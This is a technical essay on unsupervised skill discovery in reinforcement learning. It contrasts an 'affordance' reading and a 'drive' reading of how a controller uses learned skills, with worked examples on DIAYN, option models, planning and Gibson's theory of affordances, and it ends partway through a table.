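# Affordances or drives: two readings of the skills an agent discovers for itself

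## Skills, controllers and the two readings

Unsupervised skill discovery is a branch of reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Usually a designer picks the reward to fit a task, but in skill discovery the agent has no task at first. It computes its own reward, for example from how well a second program watching it can guess which behaviour it is running. It practises until it has a stock of distinct behaviours, called skills, such as crossing the room or turning on the spot. Later somebody sets the agent a task, and a higher-level part of the agent, the controller, learns which skill to run and when.

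On the affordance reading, a skill is one more thing the controller can do, and the controller runs it only when it helps with the task. On the drive reading, the controller also comes to value the outcome the skill was trained to produce, and will give up some of the task reward to get it. The two readings often predict the same behaviour, so it takes some care to show where they disagree.

### The parts of the agent

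Reinforcement learning cuts an agent's experience into time steps. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action; the environment returns a reward, which is a single number, and moves to a new state. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy. Formally, a policy gives a probability for every available action in every state. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of all rewards to come, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less:

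G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows its policy. A doorway that gives no reward itself is valuable in this sense if there is a reward in the next room.

In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) note that there is always an optimal policy that chooses one action at a time, but that learning it is often hopeless in large and realistic environments. Hierarchical agents therefore bundle actions into longer units. The researchers compare these units to functions in a software library, which a programmer can call without knowing how they work inside.

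The standard formal version of a skill is the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) defined in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The policy π then picks the actions. After each action, the option stops with the probability that the termination condition β gives for the new state. When it stops, the agent chooses again.

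One example is an option for opening doors. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it. Its termination condition is met when the door is open, and its initiation set contains only states in which a door is present. Another example is a robot docking with its battery charger. The policy covers only positions from which the robot can see the charger, and the option ends when the robot docks or loses sight of it. Many later methods simplify this by letting a skill start anywhere and stopping it after a fixed number of steps.

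An ordinary action (a "primitive action") also fits the definition, as an option that always lasts exactly one step. Sutton and colleagues deliberately used one name for short and long courses of action because they wanted to treat both alike. An agent can therefore choose between primitive actions and whole skills at the same moment and by the same method.

The controller chooses which skill to run. Researchers often call it a high-level policy or a policy over options. It need not be learned. *Discovering Temporal Structure* also covers agents in which a hand-written program or a language model makes the choice. Training has nothing to change in a hand-written program, so the question of drives arises only for controllers that learn.

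The triple ⟨I, π, β⟩ does not include a reward. Klissarov and colleagues give the extreme case of an option that can start in any state, never stops, and maps each state to an arbitrary action. It satisfies the definition but optimises nothing useful. Most discovery methods do give each option an objective, commonly its own reward function, which is internal to the agent and separate from the environment's reward. In the survey's example, a robot acquires an option for grasping. The option's reward is positive when the robot holds the object, and training on that reward produces the grasping policy. A separate step then uses a different reward to train the controller, which learns when grasping is useful for the task. The dispute is about whether anything from the grasping reward ends up in the controller.

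### Learning first without a task, then with one

When nobody has specified what the skills are for, the agent has to supply the option's reward itself. This reward is an intrinsic objective, distinct from the task reward that comes later. *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent first pretrains for a long time in a version of the environment without rewards, then enters a task phase where it can see the rewards but has only limited experience to learn from.

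*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) turns this arrangement into a benchmark. Its agents are a simulated two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. Each trains for up to two million steps on an intrinsic objective alone, then has 100,000 steps with a task reward to learn one of four tasks for its body, such as standing, running or flipping for the walker, or reaching for one of four positions for the arm. The benchmark compares eight methods that differ only in the intrinsic objective. Some reward the agent for reaching situations it predicts badly, and some for spreading its experience widely. The three that produce skills in the sense that matters here train an explicit skill variable, a label fed into the policy, and reward a close statistical link between the label and what the agent goes on to observe.

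The second phase of this benchmark complicates its use for thinking about drives. Laskin and colleagues let the task reward change the pretrained network itself, without adding a separate controller. If such an agent kept doing something it had practised earlier, the most likely explanation would be that 100,000 steps were too few to overwrite that behaviour. Other methods finish discovery first and then give the skills to a controller, possibly without changing them again. If the skills are fixed and the controller is new, any tendency towards an old outcome would have to appear in the controller's choices, which makes it much easier to see where the two readings disagree.

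### A robot, a window and some parcels

Suppose a warehouse robot, alone on the floor with no parcels to carry, trains a handful of skills on an intrinsic objective that rewards them for being easy to tell apart. One of these skills takes the robot to the north window. Written as an option, it can start anywhere on the floor, gives a direction of travel for every spot, and stops with probability 1 at the window and 0 everywhere else.

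When the parcels arrive, the robot's operators leave the skills unchanged and train a controller to deliver. The controller can call the window skill or choose single moves. A delivery earns 10 points and each step loses 1. The direct route from the shelf to the delivery bay takes 4 steps. Running the window skill and then going on to the bay takes 6 steps in total. Without discounting, the direct route scores 10 − 4 = 6 points and the route through the window scores 10 − 6 = 4.

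A controller that has learned its task well takes the direct route and doesn't use the skill. Adding the skill has done no harm, since the single moves that make up the direct route are still available. If pallets block that route and the only way left goes past the window, calling the skill immediately becomes useful.

Suppose the controller had also learned to value the window itself at v points, on the same scale as the task reward. The window route would then be worth 4 + v points, against 6 for the direct route. If v is below 2, the robot still takes the direct route, just as a robot with no interest in windows would. It makes the detour only if v is above 2. A trip past the window when pallets block the direct route gives no evidence about v.

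### Where the readings part

Three separate claims tend to run together when people talk about what an agent with skills is after.

1. An objective shaped the skill in training.
2. While the skill runs, it steers towards an outcome.
3. The controller values that outcome.

By construction, an objective shaped the warehouse robot's skill, but that fact about the past leaves open what the skill does now. The intrinsic objective rewarded skills for being distinguishable, regardless of whether they involved windows. A skill that reliably went to the loading dock, or round in circles, might have scored just as well.

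The claim about steering concerns the skill's behaviour, so it can be tested by pushing the robot off its line halfway to the window, or starting it from an unusual corner, and seeing whether it still gets there. An option's policy responds to the state at each step, so it can correct its course, at least in states that resemble those in its training. A skill that replayed a fixed sequence of moves would reach the window only from its usual starting place, so it would not steer, even though it had a training objective.

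Both readings can accept that training on an objective produced the window skill, and that the robot heads for the window and works around obstacles while the skill is running. Someone who saw the robot only during those steps might well say that it wanted to be at the window. They might say the same of a taxi on its way to the station. They would be right about where the driver is going, but they wouldn't know what the passenger wants, which may only be to catch a train.

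The two readings differ on how the controller values the outcome. In the technical sense, the window has a value for any controller, which is the return the controller can expect from there. When pallets block the direct route, that value may be the best available, because the delivery lies beyond the window. This holds on both readings. They differ on whether the controller also gives the outcome weight beyond the task reward it expects to follow. In the example, this extra weight is v. On the affordance reading, v is zero, so the controller has no reason to go to the window if the deliveries it leads to are removed. On the drive reading, the skill and its training make v greater than zero, and the controller keeps some preference for the window even without the deliveries. The idea has a long history in psychology, where Woodworth and Allport argued that a mechanism people first use as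 a means can become a drive in its own right.

Stated this way, the readings are claims about particular controllers and particular skills, so nobody needs to settle them for all agents at once. A controller might have a strong interest in the loading dock and none in the window. A robot might also go to the window without the controller valuing it in either way. Training may have rewarded the choice so often, back when the direct route was closed, that the controller repeats it regardless of what it now brings. Such a habit would look like a drive from outside, but the controller would not do anything new to reach the window if the familiar choice stopped working.

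The example is also clearer partly because it has a separate controller. Klissarov and colleagues argue that an agent's algorithm, not its architecture, makes it hierarchical, and that a single large network may hold options and goals implicitly. Researchers would have to work out which part of such a network does the choosing before it was clear what the disputed claim was about.

### Where the word affordance comes from

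In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, the psychologist James J. Gibson used "affordance", a noun he made up, for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A level, rigid surface at the animal's knee height affords sitting, so a seat for an adult may not be one for a child. Gibson also counted dangers, such as the brink of a cliff, which affords falling off. Calling a skill an affordance therefore doesn't imply that it is harmless.

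Gibson was arguing with the Gestalt psychologists, who had noticed that things seem to invite particular actions. Kurt Koffka called this felt pull a thing's "demand character", and Kurt Lewin had a similar notion, which English translators rendered first as "invitation character" and then as "valence". Koffka thought the pull came from a need and disappeared with it, so a postbox had demand character only for somebody with a letter to post. Gibson, by contrast, wrote, "The affordance of something does not change as the need of the observer changes." A person without a letter may pay the postbox no attention, yet it still affords posting letters. Gibson did not deny that somebody holding a letter feels drawn to the postbox, but he thought this temporary attraction unsurprising and wanted it kept apart from the affordance.

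The warehouse robot's window skill can take it to the window whether or not there is a parcel to deliver, and the affordance reading borrows this constancy from Gibson. Whether the controller has a use for the skill depends on the task. When pallets block the direct route, the window acquires something like Koffka's demand character, which it loses when somebody moves the pallets. This still fits the affordance reading, because a drive would be a pull that outlasts the need, which is a stronger claim than Koffka made about postboxes.

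Later psychologists in Gibson's tradition found that affordances alone did not fully explain behaviour. *Affordances can invite behavior* (2012), by Rob Withagen and three colleagues, argues that some affordances can invite an action as well as make it possible, depending on how the animal and its environment relate to each other. Withagen's *The Field of Invitations* (2023) goes further, arguing that the concept of affordances helps in judging whether a behaviour is appropriate but cannot by itself account for what people actually do, because the world also moves them to act. Similarly, a list of an agent's skills shows what its controller could run but not what it will run. The affordance reading therefore also needs an account of choice. On this reading, the controller's aims come from the task reward, and the skill contributes nothing to them.

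One part of the borrowing does not fit. Gibson's affordances belong to the environment, although he measured them relative to the animal, whereas a skill belongs to the agent. His successors have a word for the animal's half of the pair, "effectivity": stairs are climbable, and the animal has the ability to climb. Strictly speaking the window skill is an effectivity. (Reinforcement-learning researchers have since given "affordance" a formal definition of their own, which concerns the actions that bring about an intended result in a given state.)

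The looser use is partly excusable. In *The Meaningful Environment*, an earlier chapter of the same book, Gibson observed that a tool in use becomes a sort of extension of the hand and is no longer part of the user's surroundings, while a tool lying on the table is an ordinary object. He concluded that the boundary between animal and environment can shift. For a controller, that boundary lies inside the robot. A fixed set of options is part of the situation in which the controller chooses, much as the tools on the table are part of a carpenter's situation.

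Unlike a pair of scissors, the window skill steers the agent towards the window, and it corrects the agent's course if something pushes it aside. This is where a skill differs most from the things Gibson had in mind. The drive reading starts from this difference, because something in the agent already steers towards the window before the controller has learned anything about parcels.

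## What an intrinsic objective builds into a skill

The warehouse robot's window skill came from an objective that rewarded skills for being easy to tell apart. Researchers usually put this idea into numbers with mutual information, which measures how much an observer learns about one thing by seeing another. Here the observer sees the agent's state S and tries to work out the label Z of the skill it is running:

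I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

H(Z), the entropy of the label, is the observer's uncertainty about the label before seeing the state, and H(Z | S) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Suppose the robot has four skills and picks one at random. Then H(Z) is log 4, or about 1.39 in natural logarithms. If each skill keeps to its own quarter of the floor, the robot's position identifies the label, so no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1.39. If all four skills wander over the same ground in the same way, the position gives no information about the label and the mutual information is 0.

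### How DIAYN trains a skill

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Is All You Need*, turned this measure into a training method that goes by its initials, DIAYN. It repeats a short loop:

1. The program draws a label z at random and keeps it for the whole episode.
2. The policy receives the label together with the state, and picks actions.
3. At every state along the way, a second network, the discriminator, sees the state without the label and gives a probability q(z | s) for each label.
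4. The policy earns the reward log q(z | s) − log p(z), where z is the true label and p(z) is the probability of drawing it. A standard learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more.
5. The discriminator learns which label was right and adjusts its guesses.

With four equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.25 and log p(z) is about −1.39. If the discriminator gives the true label a probability of 0.9, the reward is log 0.9 + 1.39, or about 1.28. The reward is 0 when that probability is 0.25, the chance level, and approaches its maximum of log 4, about 1.39, as the probability approaches 1. If the discriminator assigns high probability to a wrong label and only 0.05 to the true one, the reward is about −1.61.

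Label 3, for example, has no meaning at the start. If the policy happens to drift north slightly more often under label 3, the discriminator starts to associate the north side with that label. Going north then brings more reward under label 3, so the policy drifts north more often until it reliably takes a route there.

The term − log p(z) is a constant that the policy cannot influence, but it determines whether the policy benefits from continuing an episode. Without it, the reward can never rise above zero. If the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 0.9 at each step, a 100-step episode has a total reward of about −10.5 and a one-step episode about −0.1, so the best policy ends the episode as soon as it can. With the term, the totals are 128 and 1.28, so continuing is better. Eysenbach and colleagues keep the term partly for this reason, although it does not help the discriminator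 tell skills apart.

DIAYN also gives the policy a bonus for acting as randomly as it can. A skill that moves at random near another skill's ground will keep straying across the border and become hard to recognise, so the bonus pushes skills apart. DIAYN works out a good pair of skills for a simple grid of squares, in which each skill roams evenly over its own half of the grid. This solution is exactly optimal without the bonus and close to optimal with it, and the gap shrinks as the grid grows. Because randomness and recognisability conflict along the border, the objective favours short borders, such as a doorway between two rooms.

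A DIAYN skill in the warehouse would therefore tend to keep the robot roaming over one part of the floor. If a controller did come to prefer what such a skill brings about, it would prefer being somewhere in the north, which is a vaguer preference than one for being at the window.

The skills can still steer in the sense relevant to the second of the three earlier claims. In one experiment, the agent started in a narrow hallway that opened into a large room. The skills could not move apart in the hallway. After training, they left it before separating, although their first steps brought little or no reward. Results were more varied with more complicated bodies. A simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at several speeds, to flip and to fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to walk in many kinds of curve, but never in a straight line. A few skills scored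 well on the standard task for their body, although training had never used the task reward.

### What other objectives look for

Small changes to the discriminator's input can change the kind of skills the agent learns. In one experiment, Eysenbach and colleagues gave the discriminator only the ant's centre of mass, so a skill could no longer earn reward by waving a leg in a distinctive way, only by moving the whole body to a recognisable place.

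An older method, Variational Intrinsic Control, uses only the first and last states of a skill. It seems well suited to producing skills like the warehouse robot's, which end at a definite spot. Baumli, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Variational Intrinsic Control*, found that it rarely produces any other kind. The last state is usually enough to identify the skill, so the predictor learns to ignore the first. On a simulated arm with two joints, each skill moved the arm to a single position regardless of where it started.

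Their alternative uses two predictors. One receives the first and last states, and the other receives only the last. The reward is the probability the first predictor gives to the true label minus the probability the second gives to it. With four skills, "go to the window" might get a reward of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, because the end point alone reveals the label. "Go two metres north from wherever you are" might get 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65, because identifying the label also requires the starting point. The arm trained this way learned to turn its joints by a certain amount from any starting position. Baumli and colleagues describe such skills as dividing up the affordances available to the agent, and cite Gibson for the word "affordances".

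They also tested the older skills in unfamiliar places. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, training had mostly covered the upper part of the screen. When they placed the character near the bottom, skills that normally moved it to a fixed point often did nothing. So if the window skill failed to correct its course in an unfamiliar corner of the warehouse, that would be weak evidence about what it does elsewhere.

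*Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (Sharma, Gu and colleagues, 2019) introduces DADS, a method that reverses the direction of prediction. It trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and the skill label. The reward is the log of the ratio between the probability the model gives the actual next state under the running skill and the average probability it gives that state under skills drawn at random. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the reward is log(0.8 / 0.2), again about 1.39. Standing still is easy to predict, but if every skill stands still, the ratio is 1 and the reward is 0. DADS therefore favours movements that are predictable once the label is known and different from what the other skills do.

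Mutual information does not depend on how far the agent travels. Park, Lee and colleagues point out in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) that any reversible relabelling of the states leaves it unchanged, including one that shrinks a warehouse to the size of a table. Skills that hold a robot's gripper in slightly different positions can therefore score as highly as skills that cross a room, and methods that maximize mutual information often learn skills in which the agent barely moves.

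Distance-maximising methods try to correct this. They learn a map φ that places every state at a point in a new space, and they treat the skill label z as a direction in that space. The reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

If z points east, a step that moves the agent 0.5 to the east on the map φ earns 0.5, a step north earns nothing, and a step 0.5 to the west loses 0.5. Over a whole episode the intermediate points cancel, so the total depends only on how far the agent ends up from its starting point in the direction z. A constraint stops φ from placing two states further apart than some chosen distance between them, because stretching the map would otherwise raise the reward. The choice of distance largely determines what kind of skills the agent learns. Park and colleagues make this distance larger for changes that the current skills rarely bring about.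 In a simulated pushing task, their robot learned to move the object on the table, while two earlier methods had learned only to move the gripper.

### The cheetah that rolled

The objective's influence on a finished skill is easy to see in a simulated cheetah. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier distance-maximising methods taught the cheetah to move by flipping and rolling in all directions. When it learned from camera images with METRA, the leading method in the paper's comparison, it flipped in over 70% of episodes. This could do damage on a real robot.

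METRA rewards progress in the direction that the label specifies, so the direction is part of the objective. The objective doesn't specify rolling, which the agent learned during training as a way to make progress with this body. A controller that calls the "go left" skill gets the rolling as well, and may have no skill for travelling upright. The rolling shows that training leaves recognisable content in the skill, but it is not evidence about what a controller values.

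Yang and colleagues mostly removed the behaviour by multiplying the skill reward by a score, which was 1 for acceptable states and 0 for unacceptable ones. For the cheetah that senses its own position and angles, a language model wrote the scoring rule, which treats the cheetah as flipped once its body has tilted by more than 90 degrees. For the camera version, a model trained to match pictures with text checked whether each image was closer to "agent flips over" or to "agent stands normally". The cheetah then ran with little flipping and covered about as much ground as METRA's cheetah. With a different rule, the ant learned to stay out of the southern half of its plane.

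A score of this kind can also build unintended behaviour into the skills. One rival method in the comparison trained a classifier on expert demonstrations of good behaviour, but the classifier used the colour of the ground to distinguish normal postures from flips. The cheetah trained with this method still flipped in more than 35% of episodes.

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, let people guide skill discovery during training. A person watches short clips and either names the type of behaviour, such as running, or marks the clip as irrelevant. In the experiments, a program gave the answers instead of a person. A predictor is trained on these answers, and the agent gets an extra reward when the predictor classifies a skill's behaviour as its assigned type. The weight of this reward starts at zero and increases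 as labels accumulate. Their cheetah learned a backflip, which is close to what Yang and colleagues had trained out. Both methods shape the skills during discovery, before any controller exists.

### Optimal for some reward

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proved that, under ideal conditions, every skill that maximises mutual information is the best possible policy for some reward. This appears to imply that a skill trained to be distinctive has a goal that could be named, even though it might seem to have none.

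The proof describes a policy by the share of its time it spends in each state, with discounting giving more weight to early visits. For example, a robot might have just three states, the window, the loading dock and the shelf, and be able to reach any of them immediately and stay there. A policy that stays at the window has the shares (1, 0, 0), and one that divides its time equally between the window and the dock has (½, ½, 0). All the possible shares form a triangle whose corners are the three policies that stay in one place. In larger problems the shape is a polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces, and its corners are called vertices.

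A policy's average reward is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by the share of time the policy spends there. If the reward is 10 at the window and 0 in the other two states, the first policy averages 10 and the second averages 5. A mixture of vertices can never average more than the best vertex in it, so at least one vertex is always among the best policies. Every vertex is also best for some reward.

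Mutual information also favours the vertices. It equals the mean distance, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, between each skill's shares and the average shares across all the skills. If the robot's three skills each stay in one place, the average is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and each skill is log 3 away from it, about 1.10. The policy that divides its time between the window and the dock is only log 1.5 away, about 0.41. An ideal learner puts all its probability on the policies furthest from the average, so it would keep the three single-place skills and never use the mixed one.

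In this triangle the skills cover every vertex, but in general they do not. Suppose the floor is so slippery that the robot lands in one of the three places at random, whatever its current position, and can only choose between three controls:

| Control | Window | Dock | Shelf | Distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.31 |
| B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.04 |

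With A and B used equally often, the average is (45%, 45%, 10%). Control C is too close to that average to be worth including, so the ideal learner ends up with two skills. If a task gives 1 point for every step at the shelf, C averages 0.2 points per step, while A and B each average only 0.1, so the best policy for that task is missing from the repertoire. Eysenbach and colleagues found another three-state case in which the learner keeps just two skills.

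There can also be at most as many distinct skills as states. With n states, the average has n − 1 free numbers, because the shares must add up to 1. All the skills in use must lie at the same distance from that average, and this distance is one more unknown, for n in total. Each skill adds an equation, so n skills generally determine all the unknowns, and another skill would not fit. The limit fails if more than n vertices happen to lie at the same distance from the average.

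There can be far more vertices than skills. With 10 states and 4 actions, there may be up to 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, vertices but at most 10 distinct skills, and adding more labels only produces duplicates. Eysenbach and colleagues show that starting from the average of the ideal skills minimises the worst-case penalty for adapting to an unknown reward, although only for an adaptation procedure that they call idealised.

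### Why this does not give the skill a goal

A skill can be optimal for a reward without having that reward as its goal. Every policy is optimal for some reward, because if every state gives a reward of 0, all policies score the same, including one that moves a robot at random. The theorem is stronger than this. For any vertex, but for no mixture, there is a reward on which it scores higher than every other distribution of time. The ideal skills are therefore extreme, but the same extreme behaviour can be consistent with very different goals.

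The skill of staying at the window, in the original three-state example, is optimal for every reward in this table:

| Reward at window | Reward at dock | Reward at shelf | Best place if the window closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | Dock or shelf |
| 5 | 4 | −100 | Dock |
| 5 | −100 | 4 | Shelf |
| 1.08 | −3.51 | −3.51 | Dock or shelf |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Dock or shelf |

The first row rewards only being at the window. The second is mainly a penalty for being at the shelf, and the third for being at the dock. While the window is open, all of these rewards allow the same behaviour, and they favour different behaviour only when somebody closes it. If training never included a closed window, nothing in training favoured the behaviour that fits one row over the behaviour that fits another. The same difficulty affects any attempt to infer goals from behaviour.

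The fourth row shows the reward DIAYN would give this skill near the end of training if the discriminator assigned the skill's label a probability of 0.98 at the window and 0.01 in the other places. Even the reward that produced the skill is only one of many that would fit it. That reward was also different earlier in training, before the discriminator had learned to distinguish the skills.

The theorem also assumes a learner that can choose any possible policy and gives each skill its own parameters. Practical methods instead use one network for all skills, which may be unable to represent some of them, as Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge. DIAYN further differs from the theorem's learner by fixing the number of labels and rewarding random action. On the grid, its solution has a skill roam evenly over half the squares. This solution is not at a vertex, because a mixture of policies that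 keep to fewer squares would spend the same share of time on each square. A reward of 1 on every square in that half makes the roaming skill optimal, but moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares there would score equally well, so it is hard to argue that this reward explains the roaming.

### What is left after training

A skill policy can run without the discriminator. When Eysenbach and colleagues added a controller, the cheetah ran each skill for 10 steps while learning to jump hurdles, and the ant ran each for 100 steps while learning to visit five points in order. The controller learned from the task reward, and the discriminator wasn't involved. The same was true when Baumli and colleagues froze their skills and gave them to a controller for Atari games.

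Suppose someone retrained the discriminator after discovery to swap the labels for the north and south of the warehouse. The frozen skills would behave as before, although the old reward would now mark the north-going skill as a failure. The policy has kept the northward movement but no longer has any connection with being recognisable. If a controller acquires a drive from this skill, it is more likely to be a drive towards the north side of the building than towards being recognisable, because nothing in the agent measures recognisability once the discriminator is gone.

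Components used to train skills sometimes remain useful afterward. In imitation, DIAYN's discriminator estimates which skill would best reproduce an expert's movements. DADS keeps its predictive model so that a planner can forecast where a skill will lead, but the planner ranks those forecasts by task reward.

The critic left over from DIAYN's skill training, a network that estimates future reward, is closer to what the drive reading needs. When Eysenbach and colleagues fine-tuned a single skill on a task, they started from both its policy and its critic. The critic had learned to estimate the intrinsic reward, so the agent at first judged states by that reward. Starting from the critic as well sped up learning further, apparently because they had chosen the skill that already did best on the task, and for that skill the two rewards were similar. Training on the task reward then corrects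 the critic, at least in the states the agent keeps visiting.

### Rewards that fade

Some intrinsic rewards disappear on their own, which might seem to rule out the drive reading for the agents that use them. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Barto and Chentanez, 2004) describes an early example, a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. The agent has a built-in interest in changes of light and sound. The first time it happens to turn on the light, it creates an option for doing so and a model that predicts when the option will succeed. After that, turning on the light earns an intrinsic reward proportional to the error in that prediction. If the multiplier is 1, a prediction of 0.1 earns 0.9 and a prediction of 0.95 earns 0.05. The agent practises until the event no longer surprises it, then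 gets "bored", as the researchers put it, and moves on.

In DIAYN, by contrast, the reward rises towards its maximum as the skill becomes reliable. Park and colleagues' method lowers the reward for changes that the current skills already produce easily, which somewhat resembles the fading reward in the playroom.

But in the playroom, Singh and colleagues used the fading reward only to update the value function that determines the agent's overall behaviour and so serves as the controller. Each option learned separately, from the outside reward and a fixed value for reaching its event. The controller's incentive to practise therefore fades, while the option's own objective stays the same.

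The agent also kept switching the light on and off long after the reward for doing so had shrunk. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the harder events that depended on the light. Making the monkey cry out takes 14 steps, which include turning the light on to find the music block and turning it off again once the music is playing. Here the agent uses the light switch as a means to something else, which fits the affordance reading.

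In a follow-up, *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Barto and Şimşek compared agents with and without the intrinsic reward, giving both the same kind of skills. The skills greatly helped the agents make the monkey cry out, but the intrinsic reward added nothing, and weighting it heavily slowed learning. The agent with the intrinsic reward kept valuing certain actions highly long after the reward for them had gone, behaviour the researchers jokingly called "obsessive-compulsive".

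A learned value can outlast its reward because the agent corrects it only gradually. In the simplest case, if each update removes a tenth of the remaining error, an action overvalued by 1 point is still overvalued by about 0.35 after ten updates. The values of actions the agent rarely tries will take longer to correct. The agent really does prefer an action that is no longer rewarded, but more experience should weaken that preference, and it is not evidence of the lasting interest that Woodworth and Allport had in mind.

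Barto and Şimşek distinguish the playroom's reward from a pseudo-reward, which trains an option's policy but does not directly influence what the agent chooses to do. Eysenbach and colleagues also call DIAYN's reward a pseudo-reward, and it fits this definition once discovery is over and the skills are frozen. The playroom agent's leftover preferences were in the value function that governed its choices, and its designers had fed the intrinsic reward into that function.

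## How a planner can use a skill without sharing its objective

Designers can also keep the intrinsic reward out of the values an agent uses to make choices. One way is to give the controller a prediction of each skill's outcome and let it choose the skill with the highest expected task reward. Such a controller is a planner, and it provides the strongest technical case for the affordance reading.

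### From a subtask to a plan

In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) build such an agent in four steps: setting a subtask, learning an option that solves it, learning a model of that option, and planning with the model.

The subtask is the problem the skill has to solve. It specifies a quantity to sum over the steps and a final value for the state in which the skill stops. For a skill that should reach some place by the shortest path, the quantity is −1 per step, so a shorter path gives a higher total. For a DIAYN skill, it is the reward based on the discriminator. The researchers count curiosity and other intrinsic objectives as subtasks of this form, so the scheme also covers skills an agent discovers for itself.

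A learning algorithm then looks for the policy and stopping rule that score highest on the subtask. Together these make up the option.

Next, the agent learns an option model from experience. The model has two parts. One predicts the task reward that the agent will collect if it runs option o from state s until the option stops, K steps later:

r(s, o) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^(K−1) R_K]

The other part predicts where the option will stop, and discounts each possibility by the time it takes to get there:

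p(s′ | s, o) = Σ γ^k × Pr(o stops in s′ after k steps), summed over k

Suppose the warehouse robot needs 3 steps to get from the shelf to the north window. If γ is 0.99, then p, the second part of the window skill's model, is 0.99³, or about 0.970, for the window and 0 for everywhere else. Because p already includes the discount, the planner can compare a three-step skill with a single move without tracking time separately.

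The planner works out a value V for each state. It can start from arbitrary values, and it then applies the following update to one state after another:

V(s) ← max over o of [ r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′) ]

For each option available in state s, including the primitive actions, the planner adds the predicted task reward to the discounted value of the state where the option is likely to end. It keeps the highest total.

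In the warehouse, with no discounting, a delivery from the window is worth 10 − 3 = 7 points. Running the window skill from the shelf loses 3 points, so its total is −3 + 7 = 4. The first move of the direct route loses 1 point and leads to a spot from which a delivery is also worth 7, so its total is −1 + 7 = 6. The planner therefore takes the direct route. If pallets block that route, the skill's total of 4 is the best left, so the planner runs the skill.

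The skill's own objective does not appear in this update. It shaped the policy and the stopping rule, which determine where the skill ends and how much task reward the agent gains or loses on the way. The planner receives only predictions of those two outcomes. For example, two robots might have window skills that behave identically, though one learned its skill because a discriminator recognised it at the window and the other because an engineer rewarded it for being in daylight. Their option models would be the same, so the same planner would make the same choices with either skill.

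A controller can also learn the value of each option directly from experience, without a model. If it learns only from task reward, it estimates the same total of task reward and discounted later value, which does not include the skill's objective. The planner mainly makes the separation easier to see, because prediction and evaluation are distinct steps.

### A skill that prefers the hallway

Sutton and colleagues tested their scheme on a grid of 72 squares divided into two rooms, connected by a single hallway square. The agent starts in one room and has to reach a goal in the other. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode. A field of squares between the start and the hallway carries a penalty of 1 point per step, and every other step earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.99. The best route goes round the field and reaches the goal on the 18th step, which gives a return of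 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843. Even one step in the field makes the return negative, because the penalty comes before the goal reward and is therefore discounted less.

The researchers compared two options for reaching the hallway. The shortest-path option learned from a subtask that ignored the task reward, so from the start it goes straight through the field. The other, which they call reward-respecting, learned from the task reward along the way plus a bonus for stopping at the hallway, and it goes around the field.

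This bonus resembles v, the extra weight on the window in the warehouse example, except that it belongs to the skill's objective. Near the hallway in the goal's room, the skill's objective and the planner's values favor different moves. Take a square one step from the hallway and five steps from the goal. In the skill's objective, stopping at the hallway is worth 1 and going on to the goal is worth 0.99⁴, or 0.961, so the skill turns back. In the planner's values, the hallway is worth only what can follow from it, 0.99⁵ or 0.951. Turning back is then worth 0.99 × 0.951 = 0.941, less than the 0.961 for going on, so a planner that has worked out these values doesn't call the skill there.

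Sutton and colleagues advise against giving a skill the same stopping values as the main task, because the subtask would then nearly repeat the main task and solving it would probably add nothing new. On this view, a skill is useful partly because its objective differs from the controller's.

The option's route depends on the strength of the bonus. With a bonus of 1 it goes round the field, with 10 it takes a route in between, and with 100 it takes the shortest path despite the penalties. A planner that valued the hallway at 100 points would cross the field too. But planning with accurate models eventually found the optimal policy and the correct value of the start in every condition of the main comparison, including the one with the shortest-path option.

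Planning with the reward-respecting option was much faster than planning with primitive actions alone, while planning with the shortest-path option was slower. The researchers suggest two possible reasons for the slowdown: the extra option raised the number of predictions per update from four to five, and it was rarely part of a good route. In either case, the unhelpful skill added computation without changing the final policy. A planner with too little time to finish might still act worse because of the skill, so the skill could influence its behaviour without giving it any preference for the hallway.

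A later experiment used four rooms and unreliable movement. Each action moved the agent as intended with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9. The rewards and the discount factor were the same as before. The researchers produced options in four ways, and planning progressed at different speeds with each:

| Source of the options | Does the task reward shape them? | Speed of planning |
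|---|---|---|
| Reward-respecting subtasks for the four hallways | Yes, with a bonus | Fastest |
| Shortest paths to the four hallways | No | Second |
| Eigenoptions, from the layout of the grid | No | Third |
| Option-critic, from the task alone | Yes, with nothing added | Slowest |

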